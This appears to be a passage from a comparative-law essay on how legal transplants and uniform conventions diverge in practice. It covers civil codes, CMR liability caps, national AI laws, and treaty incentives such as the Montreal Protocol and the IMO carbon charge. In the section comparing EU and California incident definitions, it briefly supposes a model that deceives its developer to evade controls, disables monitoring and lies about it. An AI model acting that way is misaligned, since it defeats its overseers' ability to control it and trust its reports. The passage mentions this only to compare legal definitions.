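The French civil code of 1804 spread through both conquest and voluntary copying. Napoleon's armies took it to the Netherlands, Poland and parts of Germany. Even after his defeat, the Dutch code of 1838 and the Italian code of 1865 were largely translations of it, and Bolivia and the Dominican Republic copied it without being invaded. Graziadei gives several reasons for this success. Much of the content was already familiar in Europe, the loose wording suited different conditions, and countries could leave out parts they disliked, such as the articles on marriage and divorce. Courts then developed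 the copies separately. French courts built a broad system of strict liability for damage caused by things in a person's keeping on one article that seemed to offer little basis for it, and Italian and Dutch courts did not follow.

When a country copies a law because of its prestige rather than under force, the copying country controls the process. The original law's drafters may learn of the copy late or never, and may be surprised by it. Watson gave a less flattering explanation of why lawyers borrow, which Bakardjieva Engelbrekt quotes: "Borrowing is much easier than thinking." Foreign origins also make a new law easier to defend.

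Hope of economic gain has been a prominent motive for copying foreign law since 1990. By the time Graziadei wrote, the World Bank had supported 330 rule-of-law projects at a cost of nearly $3 billion. He doubted that better rules are generally adopted because they are more efficient, since governments choose under uncertainty and established interests fight change. Lenders and trade partners also attach conditions to money or market access, as the EU did when countries in Central and Eastern Europe applied to join. In such cases, hope of economic gain is hard to separate from outside pressure. Graziadei thought that a transfer's success depended more on how the country carried it out than on the content of the law.

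### Do copied legal systems work worse?

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001) tested a similar idea statistically in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*. Economists had argued that a country's legal family, such as English common law or French civil law, affected how well its law protected investors. Berkowitz and colleagues suspected that how the law had arrived mattered more. They reasoned that people use courts and pay for good ones only if the law makes sense to them, and that lawyers can develop only law they understand.

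They took the 49 non-socialist countries from the earlier research and classed ten as origins, which had developed their formal legal order mainly at home. These were England, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States and the four Nordic countries. The other 39 were transplants. A transplant counted as receptive if it met either of two tests when it first received a comprehensive formal legal order, usually in the nineteenth century:

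- **Adaptation.** The country changed the foreign law to suit local conditions, or at least made an informed choice between models. Japan qualified because it studied French and German law for years before enacting its civil code and left room for local custom.
- **Familiarity.** The population already knew the basic principles of the law, through a recent shared legal history or because settlers had brought the law with them, as in Australia.

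Eleven of the countries that copied foreign law were receptive to it, and 28, including Colombia, were not. Colombia had copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and it dropped the requirement of state approval for new corporations with no sign that its lawmakers had considered the consequences.

The outcome was an index of legality, or how effectively a country's legal institutions work. It combined ratings from 1980 to 1995 of court efficiency, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the government would seize property or break contracts. The regression also controlled for legal family and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

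Unreceptive transplants scored about 3.0 points lower on the index than otherwise similar countries, a gap of 70 per cent of a standard deviation. French legal origin lowered the score by 48 per cent of a standard deviation. Receptive transplants scored as well as origin countries, and the English, German and Scandinavian legal families did not differ detectably from one another. On a second set of ratings, from 1997 and 1998, the effect of being an unreceptive transplant rose to 87 per cent of a standard deviation and the effect of French legal origin fell to 35 per cent.

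In the model, the way a country received its law had no direct effect on income per person, but it had a large indirect effect through legality. Each extra point of legality raised the logarithm of income by 0.329, so the 3.0 points raise it by about 1, which makes income roughly 2.7 times as high. Colombia's income per person was $1,400 in 1994. The model implies that it would have been about $3,785, close to that of Mexico or Uruguay, if Colombia had been receptive to the foreign law it adopted.

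That figure deserves a good deal of caution because countries did not receive their law at random. Australia and Canada count as receptive because settlers brought English law there, but they also brought skills, capital and trading links, any of which could have made the countries richer and their courts better. Higher income may also improve courts, but the calculation assumes that the effect runs only from courts to income.

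The sample also makes it hard to separate the effect of an unreceptive transplant from that of OECD membership. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants belonged to the OECD, and only three of the other 21 countries did not, so the estimate depends heavily on those seven exceptions. As Berkowitz and colleagues acknowledge, countries may also have stayed outside the OECD because their institutions were weak.

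The coding also involves judgement. The results held when the team reclassified Mexico, Spain and Portugal as half receptive, and when it treated the United States, Norway and Finland as receptive transplants. But Bakardjieva Engelbrekt points out that most legal systems contain layers of law from several sources, so any single label oversimplifies. Japan, for instance, took its codes mainly from Germany and later adopted American ideas in its company law.

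Most importantly for uniform law, the study compared whole legal systems. A country that copies one rule on cargo or AI keeps its own courts, lawyers and procedures, so the 70 per cent figure cannot be used to predict how the new rule will perform. Berkowitz and colleagues' advice is easier to apply to single rules. They suggested borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage, or spending heavily on information and training before adopting the law.

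### China's Maritime Code

China has copied sea carriage law piece by piece for more than thirty years. Its Maritime Code of 1992 took the liability cap and the navigation defence from the amended Hague Rules. The Hamburg Rules supplied liability for late delivery and for the "actual carrier", a firm that performs the voyage for the one that made the contract. The Code narrowed the delay provision, so a carrier is late only if it misses an expressly agreed time. This let mainland China use parts of two rival conventions without accepting all of either.

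China's legislature revised its maritime code in October 2025, and the changes took effect on 1 May 2026. This time it drew on the Rotterdam Rules, which China has neither signed nor ratified. The clearest borrowing is the section on electronic transport records, a term from that convention. Like UNCITRAL's 2017 model law, the section lets control of such a record replace possession of a paper bill of lading. But the code keeps the navigation defence for international voyages, although the Rotterdam Rules would abolish it.

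China's law is a well-adapted transplant by the tests that Berkowitz and colleagues used, because Chinese lawmakers compared several models and chose among them. It may also discourage ratification of the convention, as Australia's copying of parts of the Hamburg Rules may have done for those rules. China now has less reason to ratify, and ratification by such a large trading partner might have persuaded other countries to join.

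China gives something up too, because its code requires Chinese courts to recognise an electronic bill but cannot bind a court in Santos or Hamburg. That may be one reason China signed the Accra Convention in October 2026.

### National AI laws on the EU pattern

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. South Korea, Vietnam and Brazil have each used parts of this approach. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and Vietnam's AI law on 1 March 2026. Brazil's version is a Senate bill from December 2024, which went on to the Chamber of Deputies.

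| | Taken from the EU pattern | Changed or dropped | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Extra duties for sensitive uses, labels on AI output, a computing threshold | No list of banned uses, a threshold ten times higher, very low fines | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Vietnam | Risk classes, checks on high-risk systems | Three classes, with prohibited acts listed separately | Ministry of Science and Technology |
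| Brazil (Senate bill) | Banned uses, high-risk systems, duties for general-purpose models | Payment for copyright works used in training, wider individual rights | Data protection authority, with sector regulators |

The Korean assembly merged 19 separate bills into its AI act, so it had many chances to adapt the European model. The act uses the term "high-impact" AI where the EU uses "high-risk", and applies it to systems in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with such a system or with generative AI. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in Korea. Much of the act promotes the industry, for example by supporting data centres.

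The Korean provision closest to frontier AI safety rules requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for responding to accidents. A government decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, as in California, so the provision may also leave out some of the most capable models.

The Korean and EU acts differ most in their penalties. Under the Korean act, a company that fails to notify users, appoint a representative or obey a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000, whereas the EU's maximum fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company could satisfy the Korean act by doing what it already does for the EU, but the Korean fines alone would give it little reason to do so.

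Vietnam's law comes closer to the EU's method of regulating AI like a product. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk, and high-risk systems must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against set requirements. Earlier drafts also had an unacceptable-risk class, as the EU Act does, but the final law replaced it with a list of prohibited acts, such as using AI to deceive or manipulate people. Systems already in use have a year to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. Government decrees supply much of the detail, so ministries can change the rules faster than the EU can, and with less public debate.

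A conformity assessment needs technical standards and competent assessors. The EU had decades of experience with both in product safety and still missed its own deadlines for high-risk AI. Vietnam copied the requirement before the European version had started to work, so it could not learn from European practice. In Teubner's terms, the rule is closely tied to a network of laboratories, standards bodies and regulators, and Vietnam will have to build its own.

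The Brazilian Senate adapted the model differently. Its bill gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to an explanation, to contest a decision and to have a human review it. Developers would have to pay rights holders for protected works used in training, which the EU Act does not require. After a political dispute, senators also removed social media recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. Organised interests in Brazil decided which parts of the foreign model survived, which is the kind of influence Kahn-Freund told reformers to look for.

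Brazil may find enforcement easier than Vietnam because it already has a data protection law modelled largely on the EU's. That law created the authority that would coordinate enforcement of the AI bill. The bill's maximum fine, 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2 per cent of a company's revenue in Brazil, also resembles the data protection law's. Brazilian lawyers and officials have therefore worked with similar concepts for several years, which is roughly what Berkowitz and colleagues meant by familiarity.

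In South Korea and Vietnam, the ministry that enforces the AI law is also responsible for helping the industry grow. Such a ministry may understand the technology better than a data protection authority, but it has more to lose by penalising a national champion. Neither law has been in force long enough to show how its ministry will handle this conflict, and South Korea's grace period rules out fines before 2027.

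## How courts turn one text into several laws

States that ratify a convention promise one another to adopt the same rule, but their judges can still come to apply it differently. They read the text in different languages, interpret it according to different habits, and fill its gaps with the law they know.

### Languages, habits and gaps

The road haulage convention, CMR, has English and French texts of equal authority. Where the English text has "wilful misconduct", the French has *dol*. French courts find *dol* when someone deliberately refuses to perform a contract, even without meaning any harm. Gruber reports in *How Article 29 of the CMR Convention is interpreted* (2017) that they applied it to a haulier that used a subcontractor against instructions. The UN sales convention (CISG) has six official languages. Basedow doubts that many judges can compare them, and thinks that courts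 usually have to resolve differences between language versions by looking at a treaty's purpose.

Judges also differ in how much weight they give to wording and to purpose. Under CMR, a haulier that loses goods must refund customs duties and "other charges incurred in respect of the carriage". In 1977 the House of Lords held that this wording covered excise duty on stolen whisky. Germany's Federal Court of Justice excluded excise duty in 2009, reasoning that the convention was meant to keep a haulier's risk predictable. The choice can determine most of what a haulier owes. When thieves took a load of cigarettes in the Swedish port of Helsingborg, the capped damages were about €20,000 and the excise duty about €135,000. The Swedish Supreme Court's *A new precedent has been translated into English* records that the court adopted the narrower reading in 2022.

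Italian courts have gone further and mostly held that CMR applies only if the contract says so, although article 1 covers any qualifying haul.

Local law also fills gaps the drafters left. The CISG entitles a seller to interest on a late payment but sets no rate, because the negotiators could not agree on one. Courts often use a national rate. If one country's rate is 3 per cent and another's is 9 per cent, a buyer who pays €100,000 one year late owes €3,000 or €9,000 in interest, depending on which rate the court applies.

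### When a haulier loses its cap

CMR limits a haulier's liability for lost goods to 8.33 SDR per kilogram. Article 29 removes the cap if the haulier caused the loss by wilful misconduct, or by a fault that the law of the court hearing the case treats as equivalent. The drafters referred judges to national law to bridge the gap between the English and French terms.

German and Dutch courts now reach different results under almost the same words. In both countries the equivalent fault is recklessness with knowledge that loss would probably result. In two judgments of January 2001, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the cargo owner must prove that the haulier or driver knew of the danger, knew that a loss was considerably more likely than not, and carried on anyway. What a sensible driver should have known is irrelevant. Rutger van Dijk, who wrote on the Netherlands in the same set of reports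 as Gruber, called the cap almost unbreakable unless the haulier or driver took part in the theft.

In Germany the cargo owner also has the burden of proof, but it only has to point to signs that make serious fault plausible. The haulier must then explain in detail how it protected the goods and what it did to trace them. If it can't, the court may infer recklessness. In a 2008 case, a haulier lost its liability cap even though it said that thieves had taken its truck from Linz airport, which had a barbed wire fence, cameras and guards. The Federal Court of Justice wanted to know whether the thieves had forced the gate or used a key, why the cameras had missed the truck and how often the guards patrolled.

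An unexplained disappearance therefore hurts the cargo owner in the Netherlands and the haulier in Germany. Tobias Eckardt, the German contributor, attributed his country's reputation for breaking the cap mainly to this general rule of procedure and much less to its reading of CMR. German courts also reduce the award, sometimes to nothing, if the sender failed to warn the haulier that the goods were unusually valuable, meaning worth at least about ten times the cap.

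### One stolen truckload

The Dutch haulier Maat agreed to carry 20 bags of roasted molybdenum concentrate, an ore product used in steelmaking, from Moerdijk to a town in Belgium for €250. The bags weighed about 20,000 kg and were worth $974,385.80, and Maat had been told not to leave the truck unguarded. Its subcontractor's driver parked overnight near Rotterdam in an area that was fenced and locked but unguarded, and 31 keys to it were in circulation. By morning the truck, trailer and cargo were gone. A year earlier, thieves had taken the same vehicle from the same place with a load of nickel.

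The cap was 20,000 × 8.33 = 166,600 SDR, or about $250,000. Two Dutch courts lifted it and held Maat liable for the full value. In 2012 the Supreme Court restored the cap, because the evidence showed a real risk of theft but did not show that the driver thought theft was considerably more likely than not.

A German court would probably have awarded the full $974,385.80. The earlier theft and the ignored instruction would have made serious fault plausible, and Maat would have struggled to show that it took adequate precautions. Maat could hardly have blamed the sender for hiding the cargo's value, since the driver knew the cargo was valuable and its value was only about four times the cap. The choice of country therefore probably changed the award by more than $700,000.

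Other countries have settled on further tests, as DWF's *Gross negligence under the CMR* (2026), a law firm's comparison, and the 2017 reports show.

| Country | What removes the cap |
|---|---|
| Germany | Recklessness with awareness of probable loss, which courts may infer if the haulier cannot explain the loss |
| Netherlands | The same, but with proof that the haulier knew loss was considerably more likely than not |
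| France | Deliberate fault that recklessly accepts probable loss without good reason |
| Belgium | Wilful misconduct only |
| England | Wilful misconduct only, which includes knowingly taking an unreasonable risk |
| Poland | Gross negligence |

The French test has been strict since a 2009 statute replaced the gross negligence standard. In October 2025 France's highest civil court ruled on the case of a haulier that had parked a load of electronics where thieves had stolen a similar load days before, without repairing the gates or warning the customer. The appeal court had lifted the liability cap, but the higher court overturned that decision because a series of serious careless acts was not enough by itself.

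### The race to court

Article 31 lets a claimant sue where the defendant is based, where the haulier collected the goods, where it was due to deliver them, or in a member state the parties chose. Once a case is pending in one of these courts, neither party may sue the other on the same grounds elsewhere.

Hauliers usually learn of a loss first, so they began going to Dutch courts at once. They asked for a declaration that they owed nothing, or no more than the cap, and expected this to block a German claim. German lawyers called it the "Dutch trick". In 2003 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that such a request concerned a different subject from a claim for damages, so the cargo owner could still sue there. Hauliers then needed a final Dutch judgment before the cargo owner got a German one.

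*CMR of EEX?* (Hoeks, 2011) follows one of these races, over a 12 kg parcel that the courier TNT lost between the Netherlands and Munich. The parcel was worth 103,540 Deutschmarks (about €53,000), but CMR capped TNT's liability at €138. In 2002 TNT asked a Rotterdam court to declare that it owed no more than the cap. The court refused because TNT had not rebutted the suspicion that its own people had stolen the parcel. While TNT appealed, the cargo owner's insurer won damages in Munich and asked the Dutch courts to enforce the award. The dispute went through six sets of proceedings and took seven years to reach the EU Court of Justice, which held in 2010 that CMR could not prevent enforcement.

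Three years later the EU court ruled on the race itself. In August 2007 a truck carrying Canon goods from the Netherlands reached the company's site at Willich, Germany, too late to unload. The driver left it there unguarded overnight, and thieves took part of the load. Canon had hired the Nippon Express group, which had subcontracted the job to Inter-Zuid Transport, which had subcontracted it again. Canon sued Nippon in Germany within days, and they settled for €500,000. Meanwhile, in January 2009, Inter-Zuid obtained a Dutch declaration that it owed Nippon no more than the cap, which MarineLink's *Landmark ECJ Ruling on Liability Limitation for Cargo Theft* (2014) puts at €50,000. Nippon's insurer then sued Inter-Zuid in Germany for the full €500,000.

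The German trial court disagreed with Germany's highest civil court and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance. In *Nipponkoa Insurance Co. (Europe) Ltd contre Inter-Zuid Transport BV* (2013), the Court of Justice relied on the EU regulation on jurisdiction and judgments because it had no power to interpret CMR. That regulation aims to avoid parallel lawsuits and to make judgments valid across the EU, so EU courts may not read article 31 as treating the declaration and the later claim as different matters.

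This left the insurer facing a loss of about €450,000. TT Club noted in *German courts must now accept declaratory rulings* that Nippon had not brought Inter-Zuid into the original German case, and advised firms to file their claims first. The University of Aberdeen said in its summary that the ruling encourages hauliers to rush to friendly courts. That criticism is fair, but the alternative was two EU courts giving contradictory judgments on one theft. The ruling made procedure more uniform but left the split over article 29 in place, which made the choice of court more valuable. The ruling also binds only EU courts, while CMR has members from Morocco to Mongolia.

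### Do judges read conventions internationally?

Article 7 of the CISG requires courts to consider its international character and "the need to promote uniformity in its application". Most later conventions contain a similar clause. Under these clauses, a judge should avoid giving a term its domestic meaning and look at how foreign courts have read it.

There is only modest evidence that courts consult foreign decisions when they interpret the CISG. Basedow cites an UNCITRAL digest that lists several dozen judgments referring to foreign decisions on the convention, while databases hold thousands of CISG decisions. This comparison somewhat understates the practice, because many cases raise no disputed point and French supreme court judgments are too short to discuss foreign law. But scholars have a name, the "homeward trend", for the habit of reading the convention through domestic law. In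 1995, for example, an American appeal court said that cases on the Uniform Commercial Code could help it interpret similar provisions of the CISG.

Courts show the same tendency when they apply the rule that a buyer must report defects within a "reasonable time". Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 1995 that about a month would be generous, and Austria's Supreme Court later presumed 14 days for both inspecting the goods and giving notice. Both countries' commercial codes expect merchants to complain promptly.

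Courts can also disagree after consulting foreign rulings. In *Abbott v Abbott* (2010), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a father's right to stop his child leaving the country was a "right of custody" under the Hague convention on child abduction. The majority held that it was and cited foreign judgments in support. The dissenters thought the foreign decisions too divided to follow. The Swedish court in the cigarette case also surveyed foreign rulings, and its decision strengthened the narrower reading but did not change English law.

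### Remedies for divergent readings

A clearer text does not always make courts agree. The recklessness wording used in Germany and the Netherlands comes from a 1955 amendment to the Warsaw Convention on air transport. It was meant to replace national ideas of serious fault, and treaties on sea and rail transport later adopted it. German and Dutch courts still diverged because their countries had different rules on proof.

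Courts could also choose between national readings of a convention the way they choose between national laws. A German court did so in 1962, when it applied the French interpretation of the Geneva convention to a bill of exchange drawn in Paris. This approach makes the result predictable, but it treats the division between readings as permanent. The Swedish court refused to take this approach in the cigarette case, and Basedow agreed with that part of its decision.

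Databases and digests let a judge find foreign decisions easily. UNCITRAL's digest summarises them without assessing which are right. The CISG Advisory Council, a private group of scholars, recommends answers. In 2004 it advised that no fixed period, whether 14 days or a month, is reasonable in the abstract. Judges may ignore this advice, so it has the most influence where they are undecided and the least where a supreme court has already taken a position. The Hague Conference holds regular meetings to review how courts and authorities apply the child abduction convention.

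A shared court can settle a disagreement if cases reach it. CMR lets states take disputes over its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but hauliers and cargo owners cannot go there themselves, and their governments have little reason to spend money on a case about a stolen truck. The Dutch Treaty Database lists seven CMR parties, including Russia and Türkiye, that have refused or limited that court's jurisdiction. World Trade Organization tribunals have interpreted intellectual property treaties more often, because whole industries had money at stake. But the organisation's appeal body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments.

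The EU Court of Justice has the best record of keeping interpretation consistent across countries. National judges can send it a question during a case, and courts of last resort generally must. It has defined "accident" and "damage" for the Montreal Convention on air transport, which the EU has joined. The EU has not joined CMR, the convention on carrying goods by road, so the court cannot interpret article 29 of that convention.

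### Vague words in AI law

AI safety laws also leave important words for others to define. The EU's AI Act describes systemic risk in broad terms, such as serious effects on public health or security that can spread at scale. The code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Commission enforces the duties, European standards bodies may later write detailed tests, and the EU Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

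A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and American law often leaves a jury to decide what is reasonable. If two countries adopted that duty, the experience with article 29 suggests that their courts could apply it differently because they handle proof differently. A court that made the developer explain its testing would find a breach more often than one that left an injured person to find out what had happened inside the company.

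Sometimes the definitions differ from the start. The AI Act and California's frontier AI law both require developers to report certain incidents.

| | "Serious incident" (EU) | "Critical safety incident" (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Any death or serious harm to health that the AI leads to, even indirectly | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage |
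| Other harm | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights duties, serious harm to property or the environment | Only as part of a catastrophic risk |
| No harm yet | Not covered | A model that deceives its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

If a medical chatbot built on a frontier model recommends the wrong dose and one patient dies, the death could be a serious incident in the EU, but it would not meet California's definition. If the same model instead disabled its developer's monitoring and lied about it, without harming anyone, the developer might have to report to California but not under the EU definition. The EU code of practice narrows the gap in one direction by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches, such as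 the theft of model weights.

Even identical definitions could be applied differently without a common court to interpret them. In the EU, national authorities receive incident reports on high-risk systems, so they could read "serious" differently until a case reached the Court of Justice. US states have no equivalent court for state law. If New York copied California's definition exactly, each state's highest court would still have the final say on its own statute, and the US Supreme Court could not normally overrule either court's interpretation.

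Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing how they decide borderline cases, as UNCITRAL's digest does for court judgments. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of incident reports each year. Other regulators may therefore learn how many reports it received but not how it decided borderline cases.

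## Rules that cost the country that adopts them

Most of the trade rules described so far solve coordination problems. A rule that stops a country's developers from training more capable AI models is more like the ban on dumping oil in a shared sea, because a country does better by staying out however many others join. A country that adopts the AI rule loses income and perhaps a military advantage.

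### Safety rules a country would want anyway

A government acting alone weighs a rule's cost against the harm the rule prevents at home. In an invented example, an AI disaster would cost the world $5 trillion, and one country would bear $1 trillion of that. A rule that makes developers test for dangerous abilities and guard their models against theft costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. The rule saves the country an expected $2 billion a year, so the country should adopt it whatever others do.

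A second rule makes developers delay their most capable models. It costs the country $30 billion a year and cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $50 billion to the world but only $10 billion to the country. A government that counts only its own country's gains will reject the rule, although the world would be better off with it.

Several benefits of AI safety rules go mostly to the country that adopts them. A faulty system in a hospital or power grid mainly hurts people in the country that uses it. If thieves copy a developer's model, the developer loses its most valuable product, so a security rule partly protects the company that pays for it. Banks and other cautious customers may also prefer a model that an outsider has tested.

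A government that wants its AI industry to grow also has a reason to reassure voters who are worried about AI. In September 2026 the US government and six AI companies signed an accord on safety controls. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) described the White House meeting as aimed at Americans' fears about the technology, at a time when communities across the country opposed new data centres.

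Companies take some of these precautions without a law. The day before the signing, for example, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. But a company bears an even smaller share of the harm from a disaster than its country does, so a precaution that is worthwhile for the country may not be profitable for the company. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute, told Rugaber and colleagues that the American people bear the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions, and called for liability and regulation. A national law can correct this mismatch without a treaty.

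### Limits on capability during a race

President Trump describes AI as a contest between the United States and China with no second place. On the day he signed the accord, he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and he asked why he would want to cooperate with China when the United States was leading.

The best argument for this position is about safety as well as money. If careful developers slow down, less careful ones may take the lead. Suppose rivals fill most of the gap, so that the delay in the example cuts the chance of disaster by 0.3 percentage points instead of one. The world then gains only $15 billion from a rule that costs $30 billion, and slowing down alone would be a mistake even for a government that cared equally about everyone.

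The argument weakens as the lead grows. Trump said that the United States was ahead "by a lot", and a country far ahead can use some of its lead for testing and still come first. The argument also assumes that the winner gains from winning. If a badly controlled model would harm its own makers as much as anyone else, the country's share of the damage matters more. In the example, a delay that cut the chance of disaster by four percentage points would save the country itself $40 billion, so it should slow down even if others do not.

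Governments disagree about whether to limit AI partly because they disagree about facts. Two governments with the same interests can reach different conclusions if one thinks the chance of disaster is small and the other does not.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled such a contest in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team can give up some safety to go faster, and the first to finish wins. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. So can better information about rivals' progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut corners. However, the model does not let teams make binding agreements. When teams can make them, information also lets each side check that the other is complying.

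### How the Montreal Protocol changed the payoffs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and industrial cleaning. They rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. Since CFCs released anywhere thin the ozone layer for everyone, each country could hope that others would pay to stop using them. Yet by 2009 every country had joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

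The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. To enter into force, it needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, a condition much like the cargo requirement in the HNS Convention. It entered into force in January 1989. Three features then made joining more attractive.

The first was a set of trade limits that required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them and importing certain products, such as refrigerators, that contained CFCs. In the oil example, a state paid 5 to adopt and got back 3, so staying out was worth 2 more than joining. Suppose each member now refuses some trade with outsiders, which costs each outsider 0.5. With three members, an outsider loses 1.5 and still prefers to stay out, but with five it loses 2.5 and prefers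 to join. The trade limits turn a collective action problem into a coordination problem with a tipping point, and a suitable entry-into-force threshold can get states past it.

Poor countries objected that rich ones had caused the damage to the ozone layer and now wanted to ban a cheap technology. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years, and in London in 1990 its members created a fund to pay developing countries' agreed costs of switching. The fund started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. If the fund covers 3 of the 5 units that switching would cost a poor state, the state gains from joining even without trade limits.

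Substitutes lowered the cost of adopting the rule. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. Some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs for less than before. In the example, once the cost falls below 3, a state adopts the rule even if no other state does.

The Montreal Protocol is a less impressive solution to a collective action problem than it may seem, because the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had a strong interest of its own in cutting them. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had cut CFCs, the United States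 would have gained about $1.4 trillion by doing so. The American government therefore did not need the protocol's trade limits or fund to persuade it, but they did help persuade countries with less to gain.

Governments could copy parts of this for AI. A few firms make the most advanced AI chips, so treaty members could refuse to sell them to outsiders, and a fund could give poorer members access to computing. But trade limits are weak against a country that makes the chips itself or can buy them from another outsider. A more capable model also has no close substitute, whereas CFC refrigerants did. CFCs had little military value, and people hardly noticed when their refrigerators changed. The closest equivalent to a substitute refrigerant would be a cheap safety method that made a capable model much less dangerous without slowing it down. Such a method would move a rule from the second kind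 in the invented example to the first.

### The carbon charge on ships

Shipping accounts for nearly 3 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the IMO, the UN shipping agency, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with many abstentions. The draft set two limits on the emissions of a ship's fuel per unit of energy, both tightening each year from 2028. Shipping companies would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help vulnerable countries.

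Like the Montreal Protocol, the framework had a fund and was hard for outsiders to escape. IMO conventions let members inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain those that break the rules. AFP's *US sinks international deal on decarbonising ships* (2025) noted that even the United States would find the charge hard to evade.

Members of the ozone treaty made it expensive to stay out, but this time the strongest opponent, the United States, threatened sanctions, visa restrictions and port levies against countries that backed the charge. *US threatens visa restrictions, sanctions against UN members* adds that Washington considered banning their ships from American ports and penalising individual officials. Visa limits would have hurt the Philippines, which supplies more seafarers than any other country, and Caribbean islands that depend on cruise ships.

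On 17 October 2025 governments voted by 57 to 49 to postpone adoption of the charge by a year. An EU source told AFP that many countries had changed their minds under American pressure. The votes are consistent with that account but do not measure how much the pressure mattered, because a government could support the charge in April and still want more time in October. Some oil producers had opposed the charge from the start, and Pacific island states had abstained in April because they thought it too weak.

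Despite the extra year, a working group ended on 27 November 2026 without a common text. Most states that spoke still backed the approved design, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reported that several delegations now argued that any compulsory payment fell outside the treaty annex the framework would amend.

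The full committee met from 30 November to 4 December and did not vote. Members agreed to base a new legal text on a three-page outline, although IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, stressed that it was "not agreed text". Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) found the outline weaker than the framework in several ways. It starts with one limit that later splits in two, but does not specify when or at what level, and it would let companies invest in clean shipping projects, possibly for profit, instead of paying into the fund. The United States wants a voluntary reward scheme that would count liquefied natural gas as an eligible fuel, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026).

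The earliest date for the new rules is now 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. IMO members will meet again on 8 April 2027 and in October, and the session that could adopt the rules may resume on 15 October 2027, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. Tuvalu has said it may take the matter to the International Court of Justice.

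Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, arguing in Gao (2026), *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, that a forced decision could make it harder to write guidelines and set up certification afterwards. He may also be right about the numbers. Adoption needs two-thirds of the annex's voting parties, and under tacit acceptance an amendment fails if states that register half the world's tonnage object. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths, and Liberia called for the postponement. But ships last about 25 years, so owners who order vessels during the delay may lock in older fuels for decades. The EU has also charged ships for emissions under its own carbon market since 2024, so shipowners already face different rules in different places.

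The shipping talks had a clear scientific target, an established agency and a majority in favour, but one powerful state and several allies still stopped them. A treaty that limited AI capability would face at least as much resistance if the United States opposed it, because most of the leading developers are based there.

### What an outsider can check

Even a willing government will hesitate to limit its developers if it cannot tell whether its rivals are limiting theirs. This hardly matters in commercial law, because breaches are usually easy to detect. A buyer who opens a container and finds wet coffee has the evidence needed to sue. Surveyors can estimate the weight of a bulk cargo from how deep the ship sits in the water before and after loading.

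Fuel is harder to check than cargo. Ships must keep a delivery note and a sealed sample of the fuel they buy, so a laboratory can measure the sulphur in it. But methanol made with wind power has the same molecules as methanol made from natural gas, so proving that a fuel is clean requires tracking it from the factory. IMO's members planned a workshop on such "chain of custody" methods in 2026 (IMO, *MEPC 84th session*, 2026).

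A chemical plant can make pesticide ingredients or weapons with much the same equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, states declare plants that handle certain chemicals. International inspectors compare the amounts a plant bought, made, used and shipped, and can take samples. Operators may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection to protect trade secrets. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

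Scientists can detect breaches of the ozone treaty by measuring gases in the atmosphere, without needing permission to enter factories. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. A study the next year traced at least 40 per cent of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

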